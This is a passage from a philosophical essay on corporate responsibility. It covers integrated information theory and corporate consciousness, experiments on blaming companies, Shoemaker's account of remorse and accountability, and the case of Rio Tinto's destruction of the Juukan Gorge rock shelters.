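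He relies instead on integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, which ties consciousness to a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ measures how much the parts of a system depend on one another. For example, the system might be a set of on/off switches whose next positions depend on their present ones. To calculate Φ, we divide the switches into two groups, A and B. We fix A's present positions, set B's at random, and measure in bits how uncertain A's next positions become. This is H(Y_A | X_A), where X_A is A's present state and Y_A its next one. We then do the same with the groups reversed and add the two numbers. Φ is the total for the division whose total is smallest after adjusting for the size of the groups.

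If each switch only flips itself, no group of switches affects another, and Φ is 0. If the switches form a ring and each copies its left-hand neighbour, each half of the ring depends on only one switch in the other half, so Φ is 2 bits whether the ring has ten switches or ten thousand. Size alone therefore does not produce a high Φ. Defenders of integrated information theory use this to explain why the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, seems to contribute nothing to consciousness.

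Christian List gives three reasons for expecting a company's Φ, the measure of its integrated information, to be low. Its departments do most of their work internally and depend much less on each other. If half the members of its board began to act at random, the other half would still behave in a fairly orderly way. And most of the thinking in a company goes on inside individual heads. He expects its Φ to be far lower than that of a mouse's brain. Under integrated information theory, when one system is nested inside another, only the level with the highest Φ is conscious, so the employees would be conscious and the firm would not.

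Nobody has calculated Φ for a company, which would be hard to do, and the theory is controversial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described a possible system that has a very high Φ but does only mechanical arithmetic. This example doesn't undermine List's argument, which requires a high Φ to be necessary for rich experience, not sufficient. But anyone who rejects the theory altogether has no reason to accept his conclusion.

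The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws the opposite conclusion in his 2015 paper "If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious". Materialists think that consciousness depends entirely on how matter is organised. Most of them would accept that rabbits are conscious, and that an intelligent alien built quite differently from us would be too. Schwitzgebel imagines aliens that look like woolly mammoths and behave much like people, but have millions of insects in their heads instead of neurons. If it would be prejudiced to deny that they are conscious, he asks, what does the United States lack? Its people exchange enormous amounts of information, and the country monitors itself and responds to its surroundings in sophisticated ways.

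Schwitzgebel argues that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. He does not commit himself to materialism, so one can read his argument as a problem for materialists. List replies that the United States is integrated only in a looser sense than the one measured by Φ in integrated information theory. *What it might be like to be a group agent* defends group consciousness against List, partly because Baddorf holds that accountability requires consciousness.

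Even if a company were conscious, it would not necessarily feel guilt, any more than a conscious rabbit would. Its experiences might be nothing like ours, and we could not tell whether any of them accompanied an apology. Someone who thinks that blame must hurt would need to know that it hurts the company, and neither Schwitzgebel's argument nor any measurement of Φ could show that.

List thinks that companies have little or no conscious experience, but he still holds them responsible. He and Pettit argue that an oil company should answer for its spills but should not have the rights of a human being. In their view, the company's lack of feeling affects how we should treat it but does not reduce its obligations to us.

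### What people say companies feel

Sepinwall's first premise is partly a claim about an existing practice, since she says that blaming *seems* to require a target who can feel bad. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz tested how people talk about companies by asking them to rate, from 1 to 7, how natural sentences about a company, also called Acme, sounded. Sentences in which Acme intended or wanted something scored high, and sentences about joy or pain scored much lower. People found it natural to say that Acme regretted a recent decision, with an average of about 6, but rather odd to say that it was *feeling* regret, which averaged below 3. That is roughly the distinction that Björnsson and Hess need, between a state with the role of regret and the felt experience of it.

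Knobe and Prinz's result may reflect their American participants as much as the concept itself. Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian found that students in Hong Kong were more willing than students in the United States to ascribe feelings to groups. They concluded that the intuition that a group feels nothing is to some extent culturally specific. This matters for anyone who defends P3 by pointing to how absurd corporate feelings sound, although a cultural difference in what people say cannot show that companies feel anything.

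What people mean by such sentences is also unclear. Mark Phelan, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols argue that when people ascribe feelings to a company, they are often talking about the people who work there. "The firm is devastated" may just mean that the staff are. If so, even a high rating would not be evidence that anyone believes a company itself has feelings, and sentences about what Acme wants or intends may also be about its staff.

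In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested how people assign blame. They recruited 614 people in the United States online and kept 513 after removing those who failed an attention check or answered in under 15 seconds. Each person read one version of a story in which Jarvis manages the potato fields of a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company called Jarvis Ltd., or a robot that makes its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not. Then either a dry season left many local people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered. About 43 people read each of the twelve versions and rated wrongness, blame, knowledge and desire from 1 to 7.

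The company received almost exactly as much blame as the man in all four situations, though Stuart and Kneer had predicted that it would receive less. Once they had set the other factors aside, knowledge accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in blame, and the kind of agent for about 4 per cent. Ratings of how wrong the act was did not differ significantly between the man, the company and the robot. Readers also said that all three knew about the pollution to much the same degree, even when offered weaker wordings, such as that Jarvis "had information" about it.

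The kind of agent had a small effect, mainly because the robot got less blame than the others when people fell ill. A robot that knew about the pollution even got less blame when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people look for a human being who is really responsible. Participants don't seem to have felt the same need with the company, perhaps because they know there are human beings in it.

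This is evidence against Sepinwall's premise as a description of what people do, but it is weaker than it looks. Stuart and Kneer did not ask whether Jarvis Ltd. could feel guilty, so we don't know whether participants blamed something they thought couldn't feel guilt. The name also suggests a firm run by a Mr Jarvis, so participants may have been blaming him. And because each participant read about only one kind of agent, the same score might reflect different standards for different agents, just as people use different standards when they call a child tall and an adult tall.

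Experiments of this kind also cannot show that blaming companies is justified. Stuart and Kneer accept this, but add that a mistake can matter morally and legally in its own right if enough people share it. Sepinwall could welcome their result as a sign of how widespread the mistake is.

Sepinwall might worry more about a finding by Waytz and Young (2011). The more of a mind people ascribed to a group, the less of one they ascribed to its individual members. They also held a group more responsible for its actions when they ascribed more of a mind to it. If the same thing happens when people get angry with a company, their anger may pass over the executives, who are the only ones who could feel it on her account.

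## Remorse, empathy and the point of blaming a company

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven workers, and nearly five million barrels of oil spilled into the sea. Shoemaker, who was living in New Orleans, recalls that everyone was angry but had trouble finding anything to be angry at. Some people boycotted BP-branded petrol stations, but BP had sold its stations years before, so the boycott mainly hurt independent owners. The anger soon faded because it had no clear outlet.

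Shoemaker thinks this confusion had a philosophical cause. BP made decisions for reasons, and some of those decisions were grossly negligent, which seems enough to make it blameworthy. But people who tried to be angry with BP itself, rather than with its chief executive or press officers, found nothing that could take in their anger. He calls this the paradox of corporate responsibility, because companies can act in blameworthy ways yet nobody can sensibly blame them in anger. He sets aside the courts, where BP's payments had passed $42 billion by 2019, because fining a company is different from resenting it.

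### What people want before they forgive

Sepinwall also thinks companies are unfit for blame because they cannot feel guilt. Shoemaker grants Björnsson and Hess that a company like Acme can have an equivalent of guilt, but he thinks companies cannot have an equivalent of remorse.

Shoemaker's argument starts with forgiveness. If you are furious with a friend who promised to help you move house and never turned up, whatever would lead you to forgive her is probably what you want from her now. Psychologists have found that people forgive more readily when the offender admits fault, apologises, offers compensation or promises to do better, but that sincere remorse predicts forgiveness best. Shoemaker thinks we value the other responses mostly as signs of remorse. If you found out that your friend had apologised only because she wanted to borrow your van, you would probably take your forgiveness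 back.

Remorse requires empathy. Psychologists' questionnaires describe remorse with statements such as "I know how you feel now". Remorseful people go over what they did again and again, but your friend felt no pain when she slept through her alarm, so going over that morning would not be enough to hurt her. It hurts when she pictures you waiting among the boxes and feels some of what you felt.

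This is why Shoemaker thinks remorse has no functional equivalent. Björnsson and Hess identified what the feeling of guilt does and other ways a company could do it. But you want your friend to see the morning from your side for its own sake, whatever it leads her to do afterwards. A company cannot see anything from anyone's side. If blaming someone in anger means demanding that they see things from your side, it makes no sense to blame a company in anger.

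The psychological evidence supports only part of this argument. It concerns people forgiving other people, so it shows what we hope for from someone capable of remorse, but not that the man with damaged lungs hopes for the same from the varnish firm.

Russell Child (2022), in *What is the point of blaming corporations?*, argues that people can forgive companies and states, though he thinks they may also be right to refuse. In his view, close friends normally need an apology to be sincere, but strangers can accept less. A company's apology has value if the company publicly recognises the wrong, treats the victims as people to whom it owes a response, and promises to behave better. The victims can accept it without investigating whether the company feels anything.

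One of Child's examples is Barclays Bank, whose wealth he traces to the trade in enslaved people. The traders are long dead, so only the bank can apologize to descendants of the people they enslaved. Shoemaker could say that descendants who accepted an apology would be dropping a complaint without forgiving anybody. That may be true, but dropping a complaint after an adequate response is a large part of what people hope for when they blame a company.

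### Blame as protest

Another way to escape the paradox is to deny that blame needs any response. Pamela Hieronymi, Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert have argued that to blame someone is to protest against how that person treats others. Shoemaker illustrates their view with an enslaved man in seventeenth-century America who angrily blames his owner. The owner is amused, because he cannot see a slave's interests as a reason for doing anything. The man's blame still seems appropriate, because he is standing up for himself. Philosophers say such blame needs no uptake, meaning its target need not understand or accept it. If this view is right, a company's lack of feeling is no obstacle to blaming it. A protester may also demand a change in conduct, which a company can make.

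Child gives a similar reason for blaming companies even when it does no good. The people who blame them are often weaker than the companies, and blaming is a way to keep their dignity and self-respect. That would give the man who cannot climb his stairs a good reason to write to the firm, even if nobody there reads his letter.

Shoemaker accepts that some blame is protest, but not all. You can blame a husband who let you down through weakness, even though he has never doubted that you matter and you have no attitude to protest against. People also protest without blaming. Sister Helen Prejean, an American nun who campaigns against the death penalty, holds vigils outside prisons, and he thinks they are powerful because she blames nobody. He then imagines that the enslaved man's anger shocks the owner into horrified recognition of what he has done. We would find this much more satisfying than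 a protest that the owner ignored, and Shoemaker concludes that anger that has this effect achieves the fullest aims of blame.

But blame can make sense even when it cannot achieve its best outcome. The enslaved man had good reason to be angry, not just to protest calmly, before anyone knew whether his owner could change. If the owner turned out to be incapable of empathy, Shoemaker would have to say that the anger was misplaced. Many people would find that harder to believe than the claim that anger at a company makes sense.

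### Answerable but not accountable

Shoemaker's own solution is to distinguish three kinds of responsibility, the distinction Baddorf borrowed from him. Each kind depends on a different capacity and makes different responses appropriate.

| Kind of responsibility | Capacity it depends on | Appropriate responses | Do companies have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Caring about things, or being committed to them | Admiration and disdain | To some extent |
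| Answerability | Judging the worth of reasons | Pride and regret, approval and disapproval | Yes |
| Accountability | Empathic regard for other people | Gratitude and anger | No |

Shoemaker developed the theory to explain our mixed responses to certain people. Someone with a mild intellectual disability may have enough empathy to deserve gratitude or anger, but struggle too much with abstract reasons to answer for her decisions. He thinks psychopaths may deserve disdain for their cruelty, but not anger or moral disapproval, because their empathy and judgment are both seriously impaired.

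BP could weigh reasons, make decisions and explain them, so people could ask why it had taken such risks and disapprove of the answer. It could even have an equivalent of regret, which on this view involves judging that a decision was poor and changing how one makes such decisions. But it had no empathy, so it was not accountable. BP was therefore blameworthy and open to blame in the sense of being answerable for its decisions, but not in the sense of being accountable for them.

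If Shoemaker is right, P1 is true of accountability but false of answerability, and a company can be responsible for a wrong without being able to feel anything about it. LeBar is wary of making companies second-class members of the moral community for lacking certain emotions, because people could demote human beings for the same reason. This worry applies less to Shoemaker's theory than it seems to, since he does not rank the three kinds of responsibility or regard people who lack one of them as only partly responsible.

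### Whether BP could mean it

Gunnar Björnsson objects to Shoemaker with an imaginary case about BP. You write the company an angry letter, and it sends a personal reply that shows it understands why you are outraged. It has brought in independent experts to investigate. It admits that it gave too little thought to safety and to the people and wildlife it might harm, and it promises to do all it reasonably can to repair the damage. It also meets regularly to review its progress and ask what it should have done differently, which looks rather like rumination. If you were convinced that BP was not doing all this just to get rid of you, you might well stop being angry.

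Shoemaker replies that these are all decisions and actions, which in human quarrels are only signs of the remorse that people want. BP has given you good reason to stop protesting, because protesters demand only action. But you might start to wonder whether BP meant it. If you wondered this about a friend, there would be a fact to discover, even if you never discovered it. In a pure case of corporate agency, he argues, you already have all the facts, and none of them settles the question.

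Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, reply that we cannot be certain a human being is sincere either, because we have no direct access to their mind. The best we can hope for from anyone is a credible signal of sincerity. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is that BP has no sincerity to signal.

A better reply is to identify the missing fact. By the test in *Corporate Sincerity*, a company means what it says if the values it expresses are guiding it. For BP's letter, the missing fact would be whether concern for rig workers and people on the coast shaped BP's response. Evidence could come from its safety budget, or from whether it delayed a profitable well to repeat a test.

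*Corporate Sincerity* is about religious exemptions and moral credit rather than apologies, but one of its cases shows how people already argue about such facts. Hobby Lobby, an American chain of craft shops, asked for an exemption from subsidising certain contraceptives for its employees because of its biblical principles. Critics pointed out that it had spent nearly a decade smuggling historical artefacts from Iraq, in breach of the biblical rule against theft. Supporters pointed to its religious donations and its closing on Sundays. Both sides looked at whether the company kept to its principles elsewhere, which they could do without knowing what it felt.

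So there can be a fact about whether BP is committed to what it says. Shoemaker could accept this and still deny that BP feels remorse, because commitment does not require anyone to see things from the victims' side. *Corporate Moral Credit* responds by describing care as understanding what it is like for someone to live with the results of one's actions, keeping track of what harms her, and wanting to remove it. In deliberation, that understanding supplies information about her condition, which a company can collect. For example, a dairy firm might investigate whether a new cheese's packaging encourages people to eat too much, or whether waste from its supply chain harms them. On this account, we look for feeling in people because it normally accompanies care, so its absence is much weaker evidence of indifference in an agent that cannot feel.

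The disagreement is about what an injured person wants. The varnish firm could survey its customers, learn how many can no longer climb their stairs, and fit stairlifts for all of them. It would then have taken them into account about as well as anyone could, and some of them would want nothing more. Others would also want somebody to understand what it is like to live with the injury, and the survey would not give them that.

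### Addressing a company

Morrison and colleagues start from the emotions that people feel towards a company, and not from whether the company has any of its own. They build on *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), in which Stephen Darwall explains morality through the claims that people make on one another. Suppose Jane tells John that he is harassing her. John might stop because he thinks harassment is bad in general, in which case Jane has merely told him something relevant. Or he might stop because Jane is entitled to demand it of him. Darwall thinks moral agents must be able to respond in the second way, and he calls this ability second-personal competence. Morrison and colleagues say that a company has it, and is therefore a moral agent, if and only if it meets three conditions:

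- Attitude: other agents can form reactive attitudes, such as resentment, towards the company.
- Address: they can start a dialogue by expressing those attitudes to it.
- Authority: the company can acknowledge their moral authority. It must be able to give weight to their claims because of who makes them, look at its own conduct from their standpoint, and respond by justifying itself or by admitting fault, making amends and changing.

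None of the conditions requires the company to feel anything. It only has to be able to conclude that guilt would be appropriate if it were human, which is close to what a board must do under Gibbard's theory of moral judgment.

You can speak to a person directly, but you can address a company only through a forum, such as a contact form, a social media site or a court. For a company to meet the Address Condition, Morrison and colleagues therefore require that everyone, or someone acting for them, has access to at least one forum, and that the company has a procedure for feeding what people say there into its decisions. Employing somebody to read the comments is not enough unless she has to pass them on. This suggests a simpler explanation of the frustration in New Orleans. People may have gone to the petrol stations because they could find no other part of BP, and nothing they said there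 would have reached the board. If so, part of what Shoemaker noticed was a fault in BP's channels of communication, which BP could have corrected.

Morrison and colleagues illustrate the Authority Condition with an imaginary charity, ImpactCo, which runs schools in developing countries and whose top priority is to keep operating. It learns that an employee has sexually abused pupils, weighs justice for them against the donations it would lose, and covers up the abuse. ImpactCo can reason and even revise its goals, but the children matter to it only insofar as they affect its mission, so Morrison and colleagues conclude that it is not a moral agent.

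This is awkward, because an organisation can then escape moral responsibility by having a bad enough culture. Morrison and colleagues point out that the state could still punish it, since punishment can be useful even for things that are not moral agents, as when we train dogs. But most people would think ImpactCo deserved much worse than a dog does. Shoemaker's theory more plausibly implies that ImpactCo is answerable for the cover-up, because it knew what it was doing and could say why.

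Morrison and colleagues do not claim that any actual company meets their conditions, but they give a good example of how closely anger at a company follows the way it responds. In April 2017 David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, was seriously injured when he was forcibly removed from a United Airlines flight. United at first tried to blame him, which brought a surge of abuse and threats of a boycott. When it did apologise, a public relations specialist called the apology "through-gritted-teeth". People treated the attempt to blame Dao as a second wrong, as they would have if a person had made it.

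### Executives who feel remorse for the company

LeBar agrees with Shoemaker that there is no substitute for felt remorse, but he thinks a company can provide it through its executives. His evidence is Mitsubishi's apology to James Murphy, one of several hundred American prisoners of war who had to work in its Osarizawa copper mine in 1944 and 1945. The prisoners had two hours of heating a day, and many died of pneumonia. In 2009 the Japanese ambassador had offered an apology to many groups at once, and some former prisoners, including Murphy, turned their backs and left the room.

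In 2015 seven Mitsubishi executives apologised to Murphy in person for specific mistreatment, such as the lack of food and medical care. One of them, Hikaru Kimura, said he felt "a pained sense of ethical responsibility as a fellow human being", and all seven bowed. Murphy said afterwards that it was almost embarrassing, because he had not expected so much feeling. LeBar infers that the apology satisfied Murphy partly because of the executives' feelings.

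The two apologies also differed in who gave them and who received them. The ambassador spoke for a government and addressed nearly everyone who had suffered in the war, whereas the executives spoke for the company that ran the mine and addressed a man who had worked in it. We can't tell how much of Murphy's satisfaction came from the feeling rather than from finally hearing that company admit what he wanted it to admit.

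LeBar rejects the idea that the executives felt remorse vicariously, as Tollefsen might suggest. Tollefsen compares corporate emotion to the embarrassment she would feel for her husband if he slipped and fell, which depends on imagining herself in his place. A company has no experiences, so LeBar thinks nobody can imagine being in its place. He also doubts that Acme's indignation is enough to make it a member of the moral community, because Acme reacts only to a wrong against itself, while people are also indignant about wrongs done to strangers. This second objection is not very strong, because a firm could have a rule against buying from anyone who uses forced labour and apply it to a supplier whose victims it has never dealt with.

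LeBar's own proposal extends French's idea that a company's rules can turn an employee's apology into the company's regret. The rules might also make an authorised executive's remorse the company's remorse, but unlike French, LeBar insists that a human being must actually feel it. He presents the proposal as a claim about how we interpret what executives do, and calls it suggestive rather than conclusive.

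It fits Murphy's reaction, but it fits Shoemaker's definition of remorse less well. Shoemaker defines remorse as pain at what *I* did to you, and Kimura had done nothing to Murphy. Kimura could empathise with him, but when he spoke "as a fellow human being" he sounded more like he was speaking for himself than for a mining company. A cynical company could also choose its most tender-hearted executive to apologise. Her remorse would be real and properly authorised, but we would still want to know whether the company meant to change.

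### Costs a company cannot avoid

Shoemaker ends by conceding a point he credits to the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun, that perhaps people really want sincerity from a wrongdoer, and remorse is only the human way of showing it. He draws on the economist Robert Frank, who argued that emotions work as commitment devices. Because they are hard to fake and can work against our short-term interests, they show other people that we will keep to our values even when we don't benefit. A company could install a similar device, a response that any wrong it commits triggers automatically, whatever the damage to its short-term profits. Shoemaker compares it to Cold War doomsday devices. It would have to cost enough to convince people that the company was sincere, and the company could not treat it as a mere cost of doing business. He thinks it would make a company accountable, at least to some extent,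 but that companies would have to do much more than they do now.

The varnish firm might, for example, put a large sum in a trust and require the trustees to pay injured customers whenever an independent laboratory found a product harmful. The board could drop an ordinary compensation policy when it became expensive, but it could not drop this one if it had no way to get the money back. Much of BP's $42 billion cost came from legal proceedings, so it is poor evidence of what BP would have chosen to bind itself to.

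Child also thinks reparations must be burdensome to give weight to an apology. However, he discusses Indian politician Shashi Tharoor's suggestion that Britain atone for colonial rule by paying India one pound a year for two hundred years, an expense no government would notice. If the payment meant anything, it would be because Britain had to acknowledge the wrong again every year, which is closer to rumination than one large payment. The varnish firm could do something similar by publishing an annual report on the people it injured, and this might persuade those people more than a larger payment.

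It also matters who bears the cost. Child notes that in 2013 the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase received a 74 per cent raise, although the bank had paid $13 billion in fines over its role in the financial crisis and 7,500 employees had lost their jobs. Remorse hurts the person who did the wrong, but a company's costly response may mostly hurt junior staff who had no part in it. A firm could reduce this problem by taking the money from executives' bonuses first.

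Unlike remorse, the payments would also continue if the firm stopped caring about its customers, because the trustees would go on making them. The payments would therefore show only that the firm had cared when it set up the trust. To show that it still cared, the firm would have to do things that nothing forced it to do, such as withdrawing the varnish before the laboratory reported.

The concession weakens Shoemaker's original argument more than he acknowledges. He had argued that nothing could replace seeing the harm from the victim's side, which a trust fund cannot do. If a trust fund can still make a firm partly accountable, then accountability does not strictly require empathy, and companies fall short of accountability partly because of how people have set them up.

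## Corporations compared with psychopaths: Rio Tinto at Juukan Gorge

If companies fall short of accountability partly because of how people have set them up, people could set them up better. The Canadian law professor Joel Bakan is less hopeful. In *The Corporation* (2004), he argued that companies are callous by design. He thinks that most people who run companies are decent, but that the company itself is a psychopath because it is "unable to feel genuine concern for others in any context", in a phrase Rich quotes.

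### What the checklist can show

Bakan asked Robert Hare, who devised the Hare Psychopathy Checklist, to compare companies with it. Hare found a close match, because companies put other people at risk to reach their goals, manipulate public opinion, avoid responsibility and feel no remorse. People readily make this comparison because, as Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Machiavelli Inc* explains, they judge a company's character much as they judge a person's.

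But the items about feeling don't distinguish one organisation from another. If organisations feel nothing, a hospice lacks remorse as much as an arms manufacturer does. Items about conduct, such as lying and recklessness, do distinguish them, but Bakan would need a fair sample of companies to show that they generally behave this way. Hare later objected on these grounds, and thought that some companies might qualify as psychopaths but most would not. Other items, such as those about a person's childhood and marriages, have no corporate counterpart. The match therefore adds little to the claim that companies feel nothing, which few people dispute, and it doesn't establish that they are callous by nature.

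The comparison may also give the wrong idea of psychopaths. *Are Corporations Like Psychopaths?* (Schwenkenbecher 2024) notes that people who call companies psychopaths usually mean that they pursue their own interests ruthlessly and cleverly. But clinicians often describe psychopaths as people who act on impulse and damage their own interests. Some neuroscientists trace this to a bottleneck in attention that helps psychopaths ignore distractions when they have one simple goal, but makes it hard for them to combine several kinds of information. Schwenkenbecher thinks a company can have a similar defect, and her example is the mining company Rio Tinto.

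### What Rio Tinto knew and how it decided

On 24 May 2020 Rio Tinto blew up two rock shelters at Juukan Gorge, in the Pilbara region of Western Australia, to expand an iron ore mine. The gorge is sacred to its traditional owners, the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people (PKKP), and people had used the shelters for about 46,000 years. Parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Northern Australia investigated for more than a year. Its final report, *A Way Forward* (2021), describes a decision that took shape over many years.

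By March 2013 Rio Tinto had four designs for the pit, three of which would have spared the shelters. It chose the fourth to reach more high-grade ore, worth $134 million according to JURIST's *Australia inquiry recommends Rio Tinto pay compensation for inexcusable destruction* (2020). Its managers never showed the PKKP the other three designs, although the company had committed to consulting them about preserving such sites.

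State law made it an offence to damage an Aboriginal site without a minister's consent. Rio Tinto's draft application listed the shelters as "fully impacted", but the company sent it to a regional Aboriginal body that had negotiated for the PKKP, not to the PKKP's own corporation. The regional body did not pass it on. The minister gave consent in December 2013.

In 2014 archaeologists excavated the shelters to salvage what they could. The NZ Herald lists a bone sharpened into a tool and 4,000-year-old braided hair among the finds. The archaeologists' reports showed that the shelters were far more important than anyone had realised when the minister gave consent, but nobody at Rio Tinto reopened the decision. Instead, staff took the shelters out of the system that warned mine planners about heritage sites, because the company had its consent and had removed the artefacts. Chris Salisbury,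 who ran the iron ore business, told the committee that, as a result, nothing alerted the people who planned the blast.

The PKKP's heritage manager, Heather Builth, says a mine manager assured her in October 2019 that the shelters were in no danger. Rio Tinto denies this. On 15 May 2020 she learned that the company would blow up the shelters within days. Rio Tinto's own heritage staff asked for the loading of explosives to stop. At that point workers had filled 226 of 382 holes, but the technical team wrongly assumed loading was finished, and it continued. The PKKP's lawyer looked into emergency protection from the federal government, but under their agreement with Rio Tinto the PKKP had to give 30 business days' notice and obtain the company's consent before applying.

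The day before the blast, the PKKP heard that workers were emptying some of the holes, and thought this was an attempt to save the shelters. According to the PKKP, the workers emptied only seven holes, to protect three other sites that the company had no legal permission to damage. Rio Tinto denies suggesting it would remove the charges above the shelters. It also says the explosives loaded on 13 May were the main cause of the damage, so stopping later would have made no real difference.

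Schwenkenbecher says the PKKP's evidence makes it obvious that they found the company disrespectful, uncaring and even cruel. This was partly because of contracts that Rio Tinto had signed years earlier. Donna Meyer, a PKKP director, told the committee that when her people wanted to discuss the minister's consent with Rio Tinto, their representatives told them that the 740-page agreement forbade it. Rio Tinto later argued that its records showed no significant opposition from the PKKP, but this is weak evidence of consent because the PKKP believed they were not allowed to object.

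### Missing information or missing concern

The committee wrote in its interim report that Rio Tinto "knew the value of what they were destroying but blew it up anyway". Schwenkenbecher thinks this overlooks who in the company had that knowledge. By the company's account, only the unit that dealt with heritage and traditional owners fully understood the shelters' importance, and senior managers did not. She calls this a kind of corporate irrationality, because the company could not act on what part of it knew. It resembles the psychopath's bottleneck, because the mine pursued one goal efficiently while information about anything else failed to get through.

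Her diagnosis also bears on whether Rio Tinto itself knew that the shelters were exceptional. On Björnsson and Hess's account, a commitment belongs to a company if it guides what the company does. The archaeologists' findings guided nothing at the mine, so in one sense the company barely believed that the shelters were exceptional. It would then be more like a person who was told that something is precious but never took it in than like one who knows and doesn't care.

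Comparing a company to a psychopath gives it a weak defence. Schwenkenbecher argues that a psychopath is not to blame for having the condition, whereas a company can avoid or repair a bad structure. If it created that structure deliberately or recklessly, the structure cannot reduce its responsibility. The committee thought the failures came from not taking heritage seriously, and found it hard to believe that Jean-Sébastien Jacques, the chief executive, knew nothing of the shelters' importance until the day of the blast.

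A company with a defective structure would have to use that structure to notice the defect, so one might ask how the company could be responsible for not repairing it. Schwenkenbecher's answer works best for a company that once did better, just as a drunk driver is responsible because she was sober when she started drinking. Rio Tinto's written standards required it to reassess such risks regularly, so it had worked out what it ought to do. A company badly organised from its first day would be a harder case, although its founders could still be to blame.

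Schwenkenbecher also denies that a lack of feeling excuses companies, because they can use their members' feelings. In 2015 the University of Western Australia agreed to host a research centre led by Björn Lomborg, a Danish economist whose work many of its academics considered too political. Their anger spread, and the university withdrew the offer. At Juukan Gorge the heritage staff also objected, but Rio Tinto kept loading explosives. The university's case shows that organisations *can* benefit from their members' feelings, but not that Rio Tinto was doing so in 2020.

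### Going down the list of guilt's features

Rio Tinto's conduct after the blast can be compared with the features of guilt that Björnsson and Hess describe. The company first apologised for the distress it had caused. In a recording leaked to the *Australian Financial Review*, Salisbury told staff that the company had not apologised for the event itself. Rio Tinto later apologised without reservation and acknowledged that it should never have destroyed the shelters.

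| Feature of guilt | What Rio Tinto did | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that it is to blame | Apologised for the distress, then for the destruction, and accepted that it was "ultimately accountable" | Met, after a public outcry |
| Attention to its own blame | Published a board review of its failures in August 2020 and a report on its dealings with traditional owners in 2021 | Largely met |
| Regret, self-directed anger, submissiveness | Cut three executives' bonuses, then announced that all three would leave | Met only under pressure |
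| Readiness to bear costs | Stopped mining in the gorge, began restoring it and funded a foundation | Met, mostly under pressure |
| Disposition to change | Began rewriting its agreements and later agreed to manage mining on PKKP land jointly with the PKKP | Met on paper |
| Non-strategic response | Acted on its failures only once the public knew of them | Cannot be judged from outside |

The change in the apology matters because only the second version admitted a wrong. The board review went further, conceding that the company had missed several chances to reconsider the mine plan. Hopkins and Kemp (2020), in *Juukan Gorge*, thought the inquiry had not looked hard enough at how senior people could have failed to know. They noted that none of the interim report's recommendations to Rio Tinto addressed this.

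The bonus cuts for Jacques, Salisbury and Simone Niven, the head of corporate relations, totalled about £4 million. The board kept all three in their jobs at first, but investors objected, and in September 2020 the company announced that the three executives would leave. Because older share awards paid out, Jacques still received more in total for 2020 than for the year before. *Juukan Gorge Caves Inquiry*, a statement by the Australian shareholder advocacy group ACCR, gives the investors most of the credit and suggests that without them Rio Tinto's behaviour might have gone largely unpunished.

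Shareholder pressure does not obviously come from outside the company. If shareholders are part of the company, their anger is a little like a person's conscience overruling her first excuses. But a shareholder who never takes part in decisions is hardly a member in the way an engineer or a director is. Some investors may also have worried mainly about what the scandal would cost them.

Rio Tinto did bear some real costs. According to the committee, the company agreed to a moratorium on mining around the gorge and helped to repair a sacred rock pool, though one of the shelters is probably beyond repair. In 2022 it agreed with the PKKP to finance the Juukan Gorge Legacy Foundation for an undisclosed sum. In 2025 the two signed an agreement that involves the PKKP in decisions about mines on their land from the earliest stages of planning. This goes well beyond compensation because it addresses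 how the 2013 decision went wrong. But written promises were also part of the original problem, and in 2021 traditional owners were still largely critical of the company's progress.

The last row is the hardest to judge, because all these responses came after the destruction had become a scandal. What the company did before the scandal is more revealing. In 2014 it had information that should have made it reconsider, but it faced no public pressure and did nothing. In May 2020, if the PKKP are right about the seven holes, it acted to avoid breaking the law but not to save the shelters. Its motives may have changed since then. A better test of them would be whether it leaves a valuable deposit in the ground when the PKKP ask it to and nobody else is paying attention.

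### Whether profit crowds out concern

Bakan attributes corporate callousness to the structure of corporations. Managers spend other people's money, so in his view they may not spend it on doing good as an end in itself, however kind they are at home. Rich considers a related argument by the philosopher Elizabeth Wolgast that moral responsibility shrinks when one person decides on an act and another carries it out, because the first never experiences doing it and the second never has to weigh the reasons. At Juukan Gorge, the workers who loaded the blast holes had not chosen the pit, and executives in London could approve of higher output without ever seeing a rock shelter.

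Rich agrees that expecting managers to maximise shareholders' wealth can lead them into unethical decisions, although lawyers disagree about how strict any such duty is, and shareholders could agree on a different goal. But she denies that the corporate form itself favours bad conduct. Membership can also increase responsibility. If Roberta's neighbour digs a well that will pollute the local water, it is not really her business, but if a group she belongs to digs it, she is involved even if she voted against it, and she has a duty as a member to speak up. Rich concludes that the form is neutral, and that its critics should aim most of their complaints at the business culture that uses it.

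Rio Tinto's history gives her some support. In 1995 Glynn Cochrane, an anthropologist, and other senior figures set up a system that made mine managers responsible for relations with local people and required them to take advice from experienced specialists. Cochrane and Bruce Harvey, another former insider, told the committee that a reorganisation in 2016 dismantled this system. Community relations went to people whose skills were in branding and public relations, and specialists left. The company sought profits for its shareholders both before and after 2016, so the profit motive alone cannot explain the change.

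The reorganisation cannot explain everything either. Rio Tinto failed to show the PKKP its pit designs in 2013 and ignored the archaeologists' findings in 2014, while the older system was still in place. The problem was not confined to one company. The corporation that represents the Eastern Guruma people told the committee that mining had destroyed at least 434 heritage sites on their land, which is also in the Pilbara. Companies under similar commercial pressure do differ. BHP, a rival, has promised not to damage sites on Banjima land without the agreement of a council that includes Banjima elders. But Fortescue, another mining company, applied for leases in part of the area where Rio Tinto had agreed not to mine.

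All this fits Rich's view that the fault lies mainly in business culture, together with laws that let companies do what Rio Tinto did. Her conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because a corporate form that is neutral in itself can still do a great deal of harm where people use it mainly to make money and the law gives others little power to stop them.

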